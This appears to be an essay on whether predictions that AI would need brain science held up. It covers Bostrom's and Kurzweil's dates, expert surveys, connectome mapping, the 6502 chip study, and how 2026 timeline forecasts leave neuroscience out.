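Some older forecasts of human-level AI included a date by which neuroscientists would know enough about the brain. Several of those dates have passed or are close, so we can check whether neuroscience advanced as fast as predicted and whether AI progress depended on it.

### Bostrom's date of 2012

In 1997 Bostrom guessed that in about fifteen years, or by 2012, researchers might know the brain's learning algorithm and a newborn's brain structure well enough to program a machine on the same principles. They knew neither in 2012, and they still don't. Bostrom had pointed out that computational neuroscience hardly existed in 1982 and that better tools were on the way, such as electrodes that record from many cells at once. The tools arrived, but researchers have collected data with them much faster than they have been able to explain it.

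His hardware forecast was more accurate. He estimated that human-level intelligence needs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by October 2005. Other machines passed the higher one between 2016 and 2018, depending on how one measures speed.

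The breakthrough in computer vision that DiCarlo describes also happened to come in 2012. The networks behind it learned by backpropagation, which Bostrom had dismissed because it "doesn't scale well". He thought that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but that training time rose dramatically with size.

Bostrom was right that the computation needed for training rises steeply with the size of the network. A network with 1,000 times as many weights needs about 1,000 times as much computation for each example, and if it also trains on 1,000 times as many examples, the total rises a millionfold. Training GPT-6 Astra on the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 would take about 20 million years. But chips improved, companies bought far more of them, and larger networks turned out to be worth the money. Bostrom thought Hebbian learning might scale better, but so far rules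 like it, which send no error back through the network, have done worse on hard tasks.

He also objected that backpropagation needs an error for every output, and he couldn't see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few specialised tasks. For language models, it comes from the text itself. If a model has 50,000 possible next words, the correct output is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for the other 49,999, so every output has an error and nobody has to label anything.

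Bostrom added four postscripts between 1998 and 2008, and none revised the date for neuroscience. In 2005 he wrote that neuroscience was advancing rapidly but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also mentioned Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to build an accurate replica of a column of 10,000 cortical neurons within two or three years. In 2015 the project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The simulation reproduced many features of the tissue's activity but didn't reveal how a cortex learns. In the last postscript, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

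One possible defence of Bostrom's guess about 2012 is that, if today's methods lead to human-level AI, people knew enough about the brain by that year, because the basic ideas of neural networks were already decades old. But in that case they also knew enough in 1997, when he thought further advances were probably needed.

He later became less specific. In an article for The Conversation, written after his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called a full understanding of the brain "a very long way off" but thought a few more basic principles might be enough. He listed three that were already known and used by engineers: the brain is a neural network, it learns through reinforcement, and it processes perceptions hierarchically. He also described routes that need little or no neuroscience, such as mathematical design and large evolutionary searches, and said nobody knew which route would succeed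 first.

### Kurzweil, Allen and Greaves

Kurzweil expected engineers to get the software for human-level AI by copying the brain, and he gave dates for this many times. In about 2001 he told Edge that it was conservative to expect a complete map of the human brain, with mathematical models of every region, within 30 years and "possibly much sooner". In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he expected effective models of most of the brain in two decades. He told Computerworld that very accurate simulations of all its regions would exist by the late 2020s. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that people would largely master the software of intelligence by 2029. He repeated that year for a functioning artificial brain when interviewed by O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*

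The date he gave Forbes has passed, and nobody has effective models of most of the human brain. A complete map of its connections by 2031 also looks very unlikely.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) explains why Kurzweil expected neuroscience to move so fast. He believed that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and that working models followed soon after the data. Twenty yearly doublings would have made scanners for living human brains about a million times better than they were in 2005, and they are nowhere near that. His assumption about models was even weaker, because, as AI Impacts points out, he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. His argument therefore doesn't show that the software and hardware would arrive together.

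Kurzweil also compared mapping the brain to the Human Genome Project, which looked impractical at first and finished on time in 2003. But the project produced a sequence of letters, and more than twenty years later biologists are still working out what much of it does. A map of the brain might similarly leave much of how the brain works unexplained.

Allen and Greaves expected neuroscience to progress slowly, and so far they have been right. AI Impacts read them as saying that human-level AI was unlikely by 2045 by any route, and they ended their 2011 article by predicting that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. It is too early to judge either prediction. But they also thought that AI research was far from building an equivalent of the brain from scratch and wasn't speeding up exponentially, and that judgment has held up poorly. By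 late 2026, AI was doing expert work in mathematics and physics, and METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that progress at Anthropic was faster than in the past.

So Allen and Greaves forecast neuroscience better than Kurzweil did, though he probably forecast AI better. That would be strange if AI depended on neuroscience as closely as they all thought. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI may turn out about right even though the reverse engineering of the brain he based it on is far behind schedule. But these are only a few famous forecasts, and someone who thinks a theory of brain learning is necessary can reply that none of their predictions of human-level AI has yet come true.

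### What AI researchers thought would help

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked a larger group which kinds of research might contribute most to machines that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They sent the questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence, to members of the Greek AI association, and to 100 of the most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 replied. Respondents could choose any number of approaches.

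| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computers | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 33% |
| Brain emulation | 29% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29% |
| No method will ever succeed | 18% |

Today's language models come from combining neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. Each of the three received slightly fewer votes than computational neuroscience, even though most of the experts replied after the vision results of 2012. But only about four more people chose computational neuroscience than neural networks, which is too few to show that the experts preferred it.

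The result for brain emulation depended heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. None of the most cited authors chose it, but 46% of the people from the conference on general intelligence did, and they supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Only 10% of the Greek association responded. Three respondents gave biology or neuroscience as their main field, against 107 in computer science, so the survey is weak evidence of what neuroscientists thought. Some people refused on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

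The question also doesn't settle whether neuroscience is necessary, because respondents could choose computational neuroscience either because they thought it would save a few years or because they thought nothing else would work. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and they describe the options as an eclectic mix without much significance. They found no relevant link between the approaches respondents chose and when those respondents expected human-level machines. Such a link might have appeared if many respondents had thought that AI must wait for neuroscience and that neuroscience would be slow.

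In an earlier poll, at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 who voted, 44 expected this within fifty years, including 16 who thought it was already possible or would be within ten. On a separate question, only 23 of 123 expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within fifty years. As a group, the voters therefore seem to have expected people to understand the brain well before machines could match it, but progress since then suggests the opposite order.

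### Maps of the brain

Neuroscience has advanced fastest in mapping the connections between neurons. To make such a map, called a connectome, researchers cut a brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice.

| Map | Year published | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | About 139,000 |
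| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | About 84,000 |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 |

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about half a billion synapses, and the researchers who mapped it had also recorded the activity of many of its neurons while the mouse was alive. The newest map in the table came out in September 2026. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. Its neuron count comes from WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Because the map includes the nerve cord, researchers can follow signals between the brain and the circuits that move the body.

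A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as this fly. Between the worm of 1986 and the fly of 2026, the number of neurons in the largest map in the table doubled about every 4.4 years on average. At that rate, a complete human map would arrive around 2110. But most of the growth has come very recently. If the number doubled every year from now on, the human map would arrive around 2045. If it had doubled every year since 1986, as Kurzweil's yearly doublings might suggest, researchers would have had a human map by 2014.

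### Why a wiring diagram doesn't give a learning rule

Even a perfect map of the brain's connections would not show which learning rule the brain uses, because a map shows connections at one moment and a learning rule describes how they change. In the earlier example with one weight, a map would show only that the weight is 0.5. That is compatible with both Hebb's rule, which would raise the weight to 0.55, and gradient descent, which would lower it to 0.45.

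A second map, made after learning, would help but might not be enough. A weight of 0.45 would rule out plain Hebbian learning in this example, but gradient descent and the version of Hebb's rule with a negative reward both end at 0.45. Telling those two apart would also require knowing the activity on each side of the synapse and what reward or error signal reached it. In practice, nobody can make the second map, because slicing the brain for the first one destroys it.

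Researchers can still use maps to test ideas about learning. For example, two synapses that connect the same pair of neurons have had much the same activity, so if Hebb's rule controls their strength, they should be similar in size. A map can also show whether feedback connections exist where a theory of error signals requires them. But the most direct recent evidence about learning came from the San Diego and MIT experiments on living mice, though these covered far fewer neurons than a connectome does.

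In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much neuroscience's methods could reveal with nearly perfect data. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor that ran early video games. They had its complete wiring diagram, and in a simulation they could record or switch off any of its roughly 3,500 transistors. They also knew how the chip worked, since engineers had designed it.

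Removing the chip's transistors one at a time sometimes stopped only one of three games from running. A neuroscientist who saw this in a brain might conclude that those parts were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. But the transistors carry out basic operations that any program might use, and that game happened to depend on them. Other standard methods, such as looking for parts whose activity follows what is on the screen, also found patterns without revealing how the chip processes information.

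The test isn't entirely fair to neuroscience. A brain has more redundancy than a chip, so losing one small part rarely stops it from working, and neuroscientists can use behaviour and evolution as clues. The chip also doesn't learn, so nobody could have found a learning rule in it. But the experiment undermines Kurzweil's belief that working models would follow soon after the data. Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want about a system far simpler than a fly's brain, and the methods still didn't explain it.

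Some teams now hope to get around this problem with AI. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others have released or begun building large neural networks trained on recordings of human or mouse brains, much as language models are trained on text. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a network that predicts brain activity will also explain it. This doubt is serious for learning rules, because Ramesh and colleagues found that quite different rules can produce the same activity.

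### What forecasters measure now

Current forecasters mostly ignore neuroscience. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their predicted dates earlier, mainly because AI could complete longer programming tasks than they had expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

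In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times as fast programmers work with AI as without it. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. For example, if programmers now work 1.5 times as fast and the remainder of 0.5 doubles every six months, they would work three times as fast after a year (a remainder of 2) and nine times as fast after two years (a remainder of 8).

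In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They all now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

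Their summary lists six ways of estimating a date. These include extending trends in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to investigate), in how much researchers say AI speeds up their work, and in how many research tasks Anthropic has automated. None of the six uses a measure of progress in neuroscience. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers of recent progress, none of which is progress in neuroscience: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when a model answers, and software that lets models work as agents. Reinforcement learning draws partly on studies of animals, but that work was done decades ago.

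Cotra's 2020 forecast used the brain as a measure of how much computation intelligence needs, as Bostrom's hardware estimate had. Using the brain this way doesn't require knowing how synapses change.

Leaving neuroscience out of a forecast doesn't prove that neuroscience is unnecessary. Extending a trend assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep doing so, and a missing ingredient might not show up in the trend until progress stalled. For instance, if automated AI researchers need to learn on the job as people do, faster programming might not be enough to build them. The AI Futures Project's models have also been badly wrong recently. In August, even the most aggressive model gave a probability below 4% to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues think had already happened by November. Lifland and colleagues haven't settled on an explanation.

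However, that error was to expect too little progress, and it was a common one. Todd checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Many people remain sceptical of the earliest dates, but some who take the gaps between AI and people seriously have moved their own forecasts earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Patel, who had interviewed Marblestone about what AI is missing, now expects superintelligence by 2030.
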